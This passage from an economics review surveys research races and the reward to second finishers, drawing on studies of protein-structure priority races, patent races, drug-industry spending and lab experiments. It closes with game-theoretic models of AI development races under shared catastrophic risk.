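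For example, suppose a project has a 60% chance of being good and costs $70 million. The first firm to invest in a good project receives $100 million, for a profit of $30 million. One firm's disclosure rate is always 20 percentage points higher than the other's. By Bobtcheff and colleagues' formulas, the best rates are:

| Second firm's reward ($ million) | As a fraction of the first firm's profit | Best disclosure rates for the two firms |
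|---|---|---|
| Up to 6.7 | up to 0.22 | 0% and 20% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 29% and 49% |
| 13 | 0.43 | 54% and 74% |
| 16 or more | 0.53 or more | 80% and 100% |

Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that regulators should make the race less winner-takes-all before promoting transparency. This result depends on a lasting difference between the firms. The model also includes only the firms' profits, so patients' interest in knowing about failed drugs could justify disclosure even when δ is low.

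The regulator could also pay for disclosure and let each firm choose how open to be. A small payment leaves both firms secretive and a large one makes both open, so neither gains an advantage. At the best payment, each firm chooses full disclosure or none with equal probability, which maximizes the chance that one discloses and the other does not. In the example, if the second firm receives $10 million, the best payment is about $8.6 million for each disclosed failure.

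## What second finishers receive in practice and how competitors respond

So far, the values of δ have mostly been assumptions. Measuring δ requires two competitors who independently pursued the same discovery and a record of what each received. The loser is hard to find because beaten projects often disappear before outsiders hear of them.

Structural biology is an exception. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the data secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the data anyway, so even work that a team abandons after uploading becomes visible.

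### Scientists who lost the race to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races. They counted a race when the first team's structure became public after the second team had uploaded its own but before the second team's was public, so the second team must have finished without seeing the first team's result. They treated two proteins as the same if their amino acid chains were at least 50% alike, and they left out races in which the two teams' results came less than two weeks apart. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, they found 1,611 races, involving about 5% of the projects.

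In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex in March 2013, a week before a team at Leiden University. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39, so δ was 0.75 if one counts the reward in citations.

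On average, the winning paper received 29 citations in five years and the losing paper received 21% fewer, so δ is about 0.79 and the loser got 44% of the two papers' citations. Losing lowered the chance of publication by only 2.6 percentage points, from 88%, and lowered the chance of appearing in one of the ten leading journals from 32% to 26%.

Winners came from the top 50 universities slightly more often than losers (28% compared with 22%), which could explain part of the citation gap. Adjusting for such differences lowers the estimated loss of citations only from about 24% to 21%.

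The average hides a wide range. The table converts Hill and Stein's results into the same measure.

| Race | Loser's citations for every 100 the winner gets |
|---|---|
| All races | 79 |
| Results released within about a month of each other | about 100 |
| Results released about eight months apart | about 50 |
| Well-known team beats lesser-known team | 54 |
| Lesser-known team beats well-known team | 117 |

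In the last row, δ is above 1. A famous laboratory that finishes second gets more attention than the unknown laboratory that beat it, although their structures are of similar quality by the archive's technical measures.

The models treat δ as fixed and account for delay through the discount rate. At an interest rate of 10% a year, an eight-month delay reduces the value of a payment by about 6%. Here, the same delay is associated with losing half the credit, so most of the loss comes from a fall in δ rather than from discounting. Some of the loss may have another cause, since the teams that took longest to publish may also have had weaker papers.

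Journal editors decide much of the credit a second finisher receives. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the beaten paper received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer once Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal. Of the beaten papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review there when the rival's result came out.

Dasgupta and David suggested in 1994 that science might give the second team so little because, once a result is public, nobody can prove that they would have reached it without help. Structural biologists can solve this problem with a confidential, dated upload, much as software companies do with a clean room. *PLoS Biology* has formally accepted submissions of scooped papers since 2018, and some journals offer a grace period, which works like Henry's runner-up patent. Editors can therefore raise δ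 without a change in the law.

Citations to a single paper probably understate the loss from finishing second. Over the next five years, beaten scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other work than winners did. The gap was 34% for those within seven years of their first publication and 16% for the rest. Winners averaged about 500 such citations each, so a 20% gap would mean roughly 100 lost citations, compared with six for the paper itself. The estimate is rough because a few heavily cited scientists raise the average. The effect is also smaller and imprecisely estimated after ten years. Even so, these results suggest that the full δ is below 0.79, particularly for beginners.

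### Carrying on after a defeat

The teams in these races had already done the research when they lost, so they had little left to decide. Hill and Stein therefore also examined 1,778 cases in which a rival published after a team had collected its X-ray data but before it had uploaded a structure.

These teams spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams beaten after uploading. Their papers more often covered several proteins, and the titles more often indicated an analysis of how a protein works instead of just its structure. The teams were also more likely to use molecular replacement, a technique that solves a structure by starting from a similar known one. In this sample, the loser received 28% fewer citations than the winner, so δ was about 0.72 even after the extra work.

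The race was moderate for these teams, since they found it worthwhile to finish. The number of other teams that gave up is unknown, because a team that never uploaded a structure left no record. The continuation threshold in this field could therefore be anywhere below 0.72 for teams that persisted and anywhere above 0.72 for teams that quit.

Molecular replacement also affects the reaction threshold, because it lowers the cost of the loser's remaining work. Under the worked example's formula for cheap copying, a competitor at δ = 0.79 prefers its rival to succeed only if that success cuts the competitor's research costs to less than about a sixth of their previous level. At δ = 0.72, the limit is about a twentieth. The example's interest rate and costs don't come from biology, but a δ of this size seems to leave most teams still afraid of losing, unless seeing the winner's structure removes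 nearly all the remaining work.

### Exaggerated fears and rushed work

How hard scientists race depends on the δ they expect. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and received 822 replies. The table compares the average answers with the outcomes of all projects and with those of a set of races closer to the imagined one. In these races, a team lost early in the publication process and one of the papers reached a top journal.

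| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists thus expect a δ of 0.41, about half the measured value. Only 9% of those contacted replied, and people who worry about losing may have been more likely to answer. The question about losing a race also covers broader kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein, which may explain part of the first gap.

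If the loser must finish its own project, competitors in the worked example work at a rate of 0.43 when they expect a δ of 0.79, and at 0.58 when they mistakenly expect 0.41. The mistake makes them work about a third faster and spend nearly 80% more per year. Telling scientists the true figure would slow them down about as much as changing the reward.

Competition can affect the quality of research as well as its speed. In the models so far, a discovery is equally good whenever it arrives, but a biologist can finish sooner by accepting a less accurate structure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, find that the structures with the highest scientific potential attract the most competition, and that researchers finish them faster and to a lower standard. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since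 the archive opened in 1971.

In Hill and Stein's model, working longer on a project makes it more valuable but increases the risk that a rival publishes first. The first scientist to finish receives a share θ of the project's value. Promising projects attract more rivals, so the risk is highest for the projects that would benefit most from careful work.

This is the best evidence from science on the reaction threshold. More rivals would not make a team hurry if being beaten were as good as still being in the race. People may also hurry to finish an important project even without competitors, but Hill and Stein find that the pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. These scientists presumably also know which proteins are important, so the difference suggests that teams hurry because they fear losing.

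### Near-simultaneous patents

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified firms that lost patent races by looking at rejected patent claims. The American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm can apply for the same invention without knowing that it is late. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims, citing the earlier application, and the rejection goes on file.

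Thompson and Kuhn used software to search 4.2 million documents from examiners for such rejections. They counted two applications as a race if the firms filed them within 18 months of each other. By this measure, 10 to 11% of patents were in races. The share was almost 16% in computing and 5% in biotechnology.

One such pair came from two makers of heart devices. Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent in April 2005, and Pacesetter applied eight months later. Both applications partly covered ways to identify cardiac events. The examiner refused some of Pacesetter's claims, but the company still got a patent on the rest of its invention.

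That outcome is typical. Of the firms that lost a race, 67% still received a patent, usually a narrower one. In slides from 2019, Thompson and Kuhn call the practice "Winner Takes More". This is true of whole projects, but the law is still winner-takes-all for each disputed claim. The loser keeps the part of its invention that the winner did not claim. Because two firms rarely invent exactly the same thing, the legal δ can be zero while the firm's δ is positive.

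Putting a number on this is difficult because the records don't show what patents earn. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, so renewals give a hint of its value. About 92% of both winners and losers paid the first fee, which was $1,600, and winners were 3.8 percentage points more likely to pay the second. For patents in general, the renewal rates were 85% at the first fee and 64% at the second, so the patents that losers kept were worth more than the average patent. But renewal data can't distinguish a patent worth slightly more than its fee from one worth a hundred times as much, so the figures show little more than that δ is above zero for most losers.

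### What patent winners and losers do next

To estimate the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that had applied for patents within six months of each other. In a race that close, something as minor as a lawyer's illness could determine who filed first. The hundred largest patent holders won and lost these races about as often as chance would predict, which supports treating the outcome as random.

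Winners were 11% more likely than losers to build on their own invention in later patents, and did 14% more of this follow-on work in total. Their later patents also stayed closer to the original one, while losers moved into neighbouring areas. Thompson and Kuhn measured follow-on work by how often a firm's later patents cite its earlier one. This is reasonable for comparing two firms that both know their own patents well, though it misses research that never leads to a patent.

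In an MIT Sloan press release, Thompson says that losers are almost three times as likely as winners to abandon their invention. This roughly matches the 2017 paper, in which 33% of losers and about 12% of winners abandoned their patent applications. In the closer races, where the comparison is fairer, the figures were 33% and 18%. These figures don't measure how many inventions were abandoned, because a firm can give up a patent and still make the product.

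Winning a race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending or profits. Large companies run many projects at once, winning some races and losing others. A model in which each firm has one project can describe a laboratory or research team much better than it can describe a large company such as IBM.

*Beyond the finish line* (Hong, 2024) argues that losing a patent race makes a firm innovate more than winning does, because of its managers' own concerns. Hong expects the effect to be stronger when more shareholders have short horizons. This could be compatible with Thompson and Kuhn's positive result, despite the apparent conflict, because Hong considers a firm's innovation as a whole, while their result is about work that follows from one invention. A firm could give up the line it lost and start several others.

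Three limits apply to the patent evidence:

- **Missing races.** If a firm drops out before applying, the race never enters the data. The races that remain are those in which both firms thought it worthwhile to continue almost to the end, which makes second place look better than it may be.
- **Doubtful matches.** Marx (2019), in *Comments on Ganglmar/Reimers, Kuhn/Thompson*, remarks that 10 to 11% is a lot of twins, and asks how many claims must overlap before two applications count as one race. He suggests checking by hand the pairs that share few claims. Thompson and Kuhn do show that their pairs use much more similar language than other patents in the same class.
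- **Unseen rivals.** The method relies on secrecy, so some of these firms didn't know that they were in a race. Their behaviour can't show how a firm reacts to a rival's effort, and the study therefore doesn't bear on the reaction threshold.

For that, one would need to know what each firm was spending while the race was still on.

### How drug companies respond to each other's spending

For *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal records from ten large drug companies. The records covered more than 17 years and were broken down by research programme, so they could compare what different companies spent on looking for the same kind of drug. The study covers the discovery of promising compounds, not the later trials.

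In a simple winner-takes-all race, one company's extra spending should make the others spend more. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak link between rivals' spending, and it disappeared when they accounted for how promising each field was, since a scientific advance gives every company a reason to spend more at the same time. When one company changed its spending on a programme, the others showed no tendency to change theirs.

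The model predicts this near the reaction threshold. But companies that were desperate to win would also appear to ignore each other if they couldn't see each other's budgets or couldn't change their own quickly. There is some support for slow budget changes, because a programme's spending in one year was very close to its spending the year before. A company can't hire and train a team of chemists in a few months.

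Cockburn and Henderson's other main finding is that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well. In a simple winner-takes-all race, the opposite should happen, because a rival's success uses up an opportunity and leaves the company with less to find. They interpret the finding as spillovers, meaning that companies learn from each other's discoveries. Spillovers raise the beaten value, L, because a company that loses one race gains knowledge it can use in the next.

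Cockburn and Henderson conclude only that the more extreme forms of waste in the theory are probably a poor description of the drug industry. Strategic models can produce almost any pattern of spending, so a weak link doesn't prove that companies ignore each other. The study's evidence counts against a δ of zero with no learning between rivals, but is compatible with races on either side of the reaction threshold. It can't be used to estimate δ, because the study ends long before any drug is on sale.

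Evidence from other industries is mixed. Thompson and Kuhn write that Lerner's early study of disk-drive makers supported Reinganum's model of patent races.

### Races in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the rewards and let people see what their rivals are doing, which solves the two main problems with field data. But the participants are usually students playing for small sums over about an hour.

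*Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model* (Isaac and Reynolds, 1988) addresses the question closest to δ. It models a race with uncertain success, derives the Nash equilibrium, and tests how research spending depends on market structure and on appropriability, which normally means how much of an invention's value the inventor keeps. According to the abstract, the results support the hypothesis that research spending is lower when appropriability is higher.

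Read literally, this means people spent less when the winner kept more, which is the opposite of what Reinganum's model predicts. Either the abstract uses the term in the reverse of its usual sense, or the experiment contradicts the standard race model. The result is therefore weak support for any claim about how people respond to δ, although later writers could easily cite it on either side.

Other experiments vary the competitors' positions. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, participants raced in random, anonymous pairs and could see both competitors' progress. Some pairs started level, and in others one participant started ahead. Effort was highest when the two were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Participants who started behind were also less likely to win.

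This fits Vickers's races, where effort is highest when the firms are close together. It fits less well with the cases in Doraszelski's simulations where the follower outspends the leader. Thompson and Kuhn mention an earlier experiment by Zizzo, with 36 participants, that gave only limited support to a multi-stage model in the same family as Vickers's.

The participants also invested more after a round in which they had learned something from their rival. This is consistent with the earlier result that easy copying weakens effort, because a spillover during the race may bring a competitor closer to the finish, while in the earlier result the loser benefits only after somebody has won. To test the reaction threshold, an experimenter would have to raise the loser's payment above the value of still being in the race and see whether a rival's extra spending made people invest less.

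### Testing the hidden, shared prize

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested the two-period contest by Halac and colleagues, in which hiding results and sharing the prize can keep contestants working. The 56 participants, mostly undergraduates in Alaska, chose whether to draw from a bag of 20 poker chips. A roll of a ten-sided die determined whether the bag contained any green chips, with an 80% chance that it did. Drawing a green chip counted as a discovery, for a prize of $40. Participants who chose not to draw received $6, so an attempt cost them that amount.

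Each contest had two rounds. Either the first to draw a green chip took the whole prize, or everyone who drew one shared it equally. Participants learned their rival's first result in some contests but not in others. Each person made 25 decisions, and one picked at random determined their payment, which averaged about $26.

The table shows what a second attempt is worth to someone whose first attempt failed, calculated from the paper's formulas for two possible bags. The values apply when both people tried in the first round. The row for public results applies when the rival also failed.

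| Contest | Half the chips green | 70% of the chips green |
|---|---|---|
| Public results, either prize rule | $7.50 | $4.82 |
| Hidden results, winner takes all | $5.00 | $2.98 |
| Hidden results, shared prize | $8.33 | $8.32 |

An attempt makes sense if it is worth more than $6. With half the chips green, people should try again in both the public contest and the hidden shared one. The sponsor should then choose a public winner-takes-all contest, which avoids paying for second discoveries. With 70% green, people should keep trying only in the hidden shared contest. A green chip is easier to draw, but a failure is also stronger evidence that the bag has none. After two failures, the chance that the bag contains any green chips falls from 80% to 50% in the first case and to 26% in the second.

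As the theory predicts, people attempted the most innovation when results were hidden and the prize was shared, and a winner-takes-all contest with hidden results could discourage them after a first failure. Under both prize rules, hiding results worked better than publishing them, although in theory a winner-takes-all contest does better with public results.

Participants could decide only whether to make an attempt, not how hard to work, so the experiment tests whether people carry on after a failure and doesn't test the reaction threshold. On that narrower question, the results support rewarding the second finisher. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that a sponsor should prefer a shared prize with hidden results in more cases than the theory suggests.

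## Races in which speed raises a danger to everyone

In the races described so far, the worst outcome for a competitor was losing to a rival. But some technologies could harm everyone, including the winner, if a competitor develops them carelessly. The value of being beaten then depends on the rival's care as well as on δ. Suppose the first reward is 100, δ is 0.25, and a disaster would leave each competitor with a payoff of −100. If the winner's product has a 5% chance of causing the disaster, being beaten is worth 18.75. If the winner cut corners and the chance is 15%, being beaten is worth only 6.25.

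Stopping is also a different kind of safe option from Thomas's safe place, which had room for one player and benefited nobody else. If all competitors stop, they all escape the disaster. But a competitor that stops alone gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) mention that the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

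*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies races in which teams gain speed by skimping on safety. It finds that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who modelled races between states, for the finding that the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest when rivals are nearly level.

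The loser's reward takes several forms in recent models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins safely gets 1 and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, so δ is 1 − W. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the follower gets a market share S and the leader gets 1 − S, so δ is S/(1 − S). In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), every company keeps a stake B and the winner gets an extra prize Π, so δ is B/(B + Π). Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line. Firms earn a continuing income, and each firm's share depends on how far ahead or behind it is.

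### When pausing is in a competitor's own interest

Roussel and colleagues consider two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A pausing state can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to developing the technology as safely as possible than to giving it up.

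One state may start with a lead, called the capability gap. Racing improves a state's position as much as a lead of 0.15 would. At the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time if both states make the same choice.

The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause, if its rival is pausing too. The figures follow from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, and a value of 1 means the catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.

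| Capability gap | Leader, W = 1 (δ = 0) | Laggard, W = 1 (δ = 0) | Leader, W = 0.7 (δ = 0.3) | Laggard, W = 0.7 (δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | any cost | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 3.56 | any cost | 2.19 |

Raising δ from 0 to 0.3 halves the cost C needed for level states to pause together. Above δ = 0.61, they are willing to do so even at C = 0, because racing brings a 15% risk of losing the prize. A gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, so unequal states need a greater fear of catastrophe to reach an agreement. With a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and C = 2, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race.

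A state whose rival is racing needs a much stronger reason to pause. When the states are level, C must be above 8.9 if W is 1, or above 5.9 if W is 0.7. If C is between these values and those in the table's first row, both states pausing and both states racing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Greater uncertainty about the technology favors pausing, because racing is then less likely to decide the outcome. Doubling σ lowers the 1.59 to 0.76.

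Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control over AI as more harmful. They cite experts' public statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't show that any government's estimate of C has passed the threshold. Their model also ends the race at the first success, so it leaves out a losing state's decision about whether to finish its own system.

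In a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon also weigh the advantage of moving first against shared risks. According to Tan's summary, they find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from an AI with the wrong goals exceeds the first mover's advantage.

### Why a larger disaster may not stop anyone

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about competitors who are already close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. In Tan's model, deployment costs the leader an amount I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the two competitors share its value, V. Otherwise each loses D, whichever of them deployed it.

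A competitor compares leading with following. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both positions, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better once V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π)

D doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects whether the leader can expect to gain from deployment at all. The leader can expect a gain only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

For example, suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each competitor $100 billion.

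| Follower's share S | δ | Value at which competitors deploy ($ billion) | Value at which the leader expects a gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no such value | 75 |

Tan calls the range between the last two columns the "suicide region". In this region, competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, because following would be even worse. A more severe disaster widens the region without delaying deployment.

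The region disappears when the follower's share reaches

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, S* is 0.4. At that share, competitors deploy once the value reaches $62.5 billion, which is also when the two of them together start to gain. If a disaster cost each of them $1,000 billion, S* would be 0.49. With an equal split, neither competitor wants to deploy first, because the follower gets the same share and saves the $10 billion. Tan expects that they would still deploy when doing so is worthwhile in itself. They might instead wait for each other, as firms did in the earlier models with free imitation.

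The disaster cancels out of Tan's comparison only because the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. If waiting might mean nobody deploys, a competitor in the suicide region would rather wait, and D matters again. Tan accepts that RAND's model fits the period before a race begins, when competitors can still choose restraint. Tan's argument is therefore strongest when a rival is clearly about to deploy.

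The disaster also matters if competitors think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose the winner takes everything, and each competitor believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 75% chance. Each then deploys at a value of $6.25 billion instead of $12.5 billion. A larger D lowers this figure further, so the competitors who fear a disaster most deploy earliest.

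Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make the leader post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. This would work fully only if the collateral were 2D, and nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe. The second is a windfall clause, which would raise S by committing firms to share extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether firms would join one. It finds that when firms' capabilities are public, they would often accept a wider range of clauses than they would have before knowing who was ahead. Firms that had joined early would therefore have little reason to back out later.

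### How far firms go before they stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, though its rival takes some of that income by going further. A disaster ends all income. The risk of one depends on the more advanced firm's technology and lasts until both firms have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than it would if it believed its rival would stay at its current level. That belief exaggerates the gain from continuing, so a firm that would stop even while holding it has no reason to continue.

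The upper limit holds because if one firm stops at that point, the other stops at once. So while both are still racing, each knows that if it stops, the danger will end, and that stopping together is better than continuing.

In one of their examples, a firm that has worked for x years has a technology with a potential income proportional to e^(0.3x). The firm receives only a share of that income:

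firm 1's share = e^(γx₁)/(e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂))

Here γ is the steepness of the split. If γ is zero, each firm gets half whatever the other does. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 0.2 a year and grows by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, each year.

When the firms are level and one stops developing, further development raises the other's income at a rate of 0.3 + γ/2 a year. The upper limit is where the yearly risk reaches that rate. The table gives both limits, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

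| Steepness γ | Share of a firm one year behind, divided by the leader's share | Lower limit (years) | Upper limit (years) | Chance of disaster by the lower limit | Chance of disaster by the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 31% | 98% |

With an even split, the limits meet and the firms stop after one year. If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose one year however steep the rule is, because firms that stay level always split the income equally. Any development beyond the first year therefore comes from rivalry. An even split still leaves a 22% chance of disaster, because both firms find the extra income worth the risk during the first year.

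A steeper split always raises the upper limit. The lower limit rises at first and then falls, because a monopolist that is far ahead under a steep rule already has nearly the whole market. Fudenberg and Koh also calculate an equilibrium in which one firm is expected to stop first. In that equilibrium, both firms go to the upper limit as long as γ is below about 1.8. At higher values, where the split is steeper, they stop at different times and both stop short of that limit.

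### Slow news and doubts about the rival

Firms may not find out immediately that a rival has stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both firms have reached the point where they would like to stop together. If they continue, a disaster comes after one year on average. Racing until then is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current yearly income, while stopping together is worth 10 times that income. Even so, if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. If news arrives sooner on average, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

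In this example, the disaster is likely to come long before 15 years have passed, so slow news alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping. It does cause some delay, because each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the resulting extra development is at most roughly proportional to the average delay of the news.

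Doubts about the rival are more dangerous. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and news takes two years on average. The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below 8.7%, both firms race until the disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop.
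- Above 17.4%, two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly. At a belief of 50%, it is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth much more than racing. They describe only what rational firms do. If the rival really is the type that never stops, the disaster is certain at any level of trust.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make disaster more likely. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails and disaster is certain. If it takes less than seven months, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon follow.

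Better monitoring of AI companies could fail to slow a race if trust is low and news still takes too long to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and they leave the problem of ensuring this to later work.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan considers a race between three AI companies and estimates how much of its speed comes from competition for the prize. The race begins when AI can do the engineering needed to develop more AI, and ends when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. If any company causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything they would have earned.

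Slowing down gives a company more time for safety research, which lowers the risk. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard (the monthly risks added up) before a company accepts it. Companies that follow a common rule accept the delay if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving their rewards later. Racing companies require a cut of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it causes, and about 7.5 points comes from competition for the prize.

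Gan also varies the size of the prize, and the table converts these cases into values of δ. At δ = 1 there is no extra prize, so the outcome matches Gan's calculation without a contest.

| δ | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
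| Common rule, any δ | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the 75% risk and the 6% risk. If the companies first have to count all the hazard they cause, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard strengthen each other's effects, because a company that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a hazard reduction as one that counts all of it before it will give up any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

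These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities, so the contest's large role is partly a result of that choice. If the risk at full speed is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when this is done first and 20% when it is done second. If the risk is below about 12%, no contest of this kind can explain a company spending half its computing power on capabilities.

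In Gan's model, if one of N equal companies slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when δ is below 1/(N − 1)² and speed up when δ is above it. For three companies this threshold is 0.25, which is also the value of δ in the main example, so a small reduction by one company leaves the others' pace unchanged. But if one company makes a large reduction, cutting its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve.

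Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so the race doesn't slow down in the model. Even if every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would offset part of the benefit by racing faster, and the risk would be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same amount of safety research.

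The companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk its research added. Gan calls this an ideal case. Real companies release their work late and keep some of it secret, and foreign competitors could use what they publish.

### More competitors and more resources

Changing the number of firms can also alter these incentives, as raising δ does. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

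Their model predicts that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay and try to win. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here the number of competitors determines whether firms race at an expected loss.

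Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the race safer, because they spend more on safety too. Above the critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a safety-first public project can lead private firms to be more careful.

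An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result about the number of players. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players choose how far to take a risky activity that destroys everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. All players choose the same level, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless. A likely reason is that each player's chance of winning shrinks as others join, while a catastrophe would harm that player just as much as before.

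In Gan's model, the effect of adding companies depends on whether each one adds to the total risk. If the total risk at a given pace stays the same, two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capabilities and three spend 50%. If every company brings its own risk, companies may work less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one to five companies. The case for limiting the number of AI companies is therefore stronger if newcomers add their own risk than if they only divide the chance of winning.

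### Race experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race online in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each round after that. The average length was nine rounds.

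The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or tied players split it equally. The loser kept only the payments from each round. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the proportion of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A player's recklessness therefore never harmed the rival, and a loser faced no risk. The experiment tested how people trade safety for speed under competition, but it left out the shared disaster that is central to the models. It also kept the prize rule fixed, so it can't show how people respond to δ.

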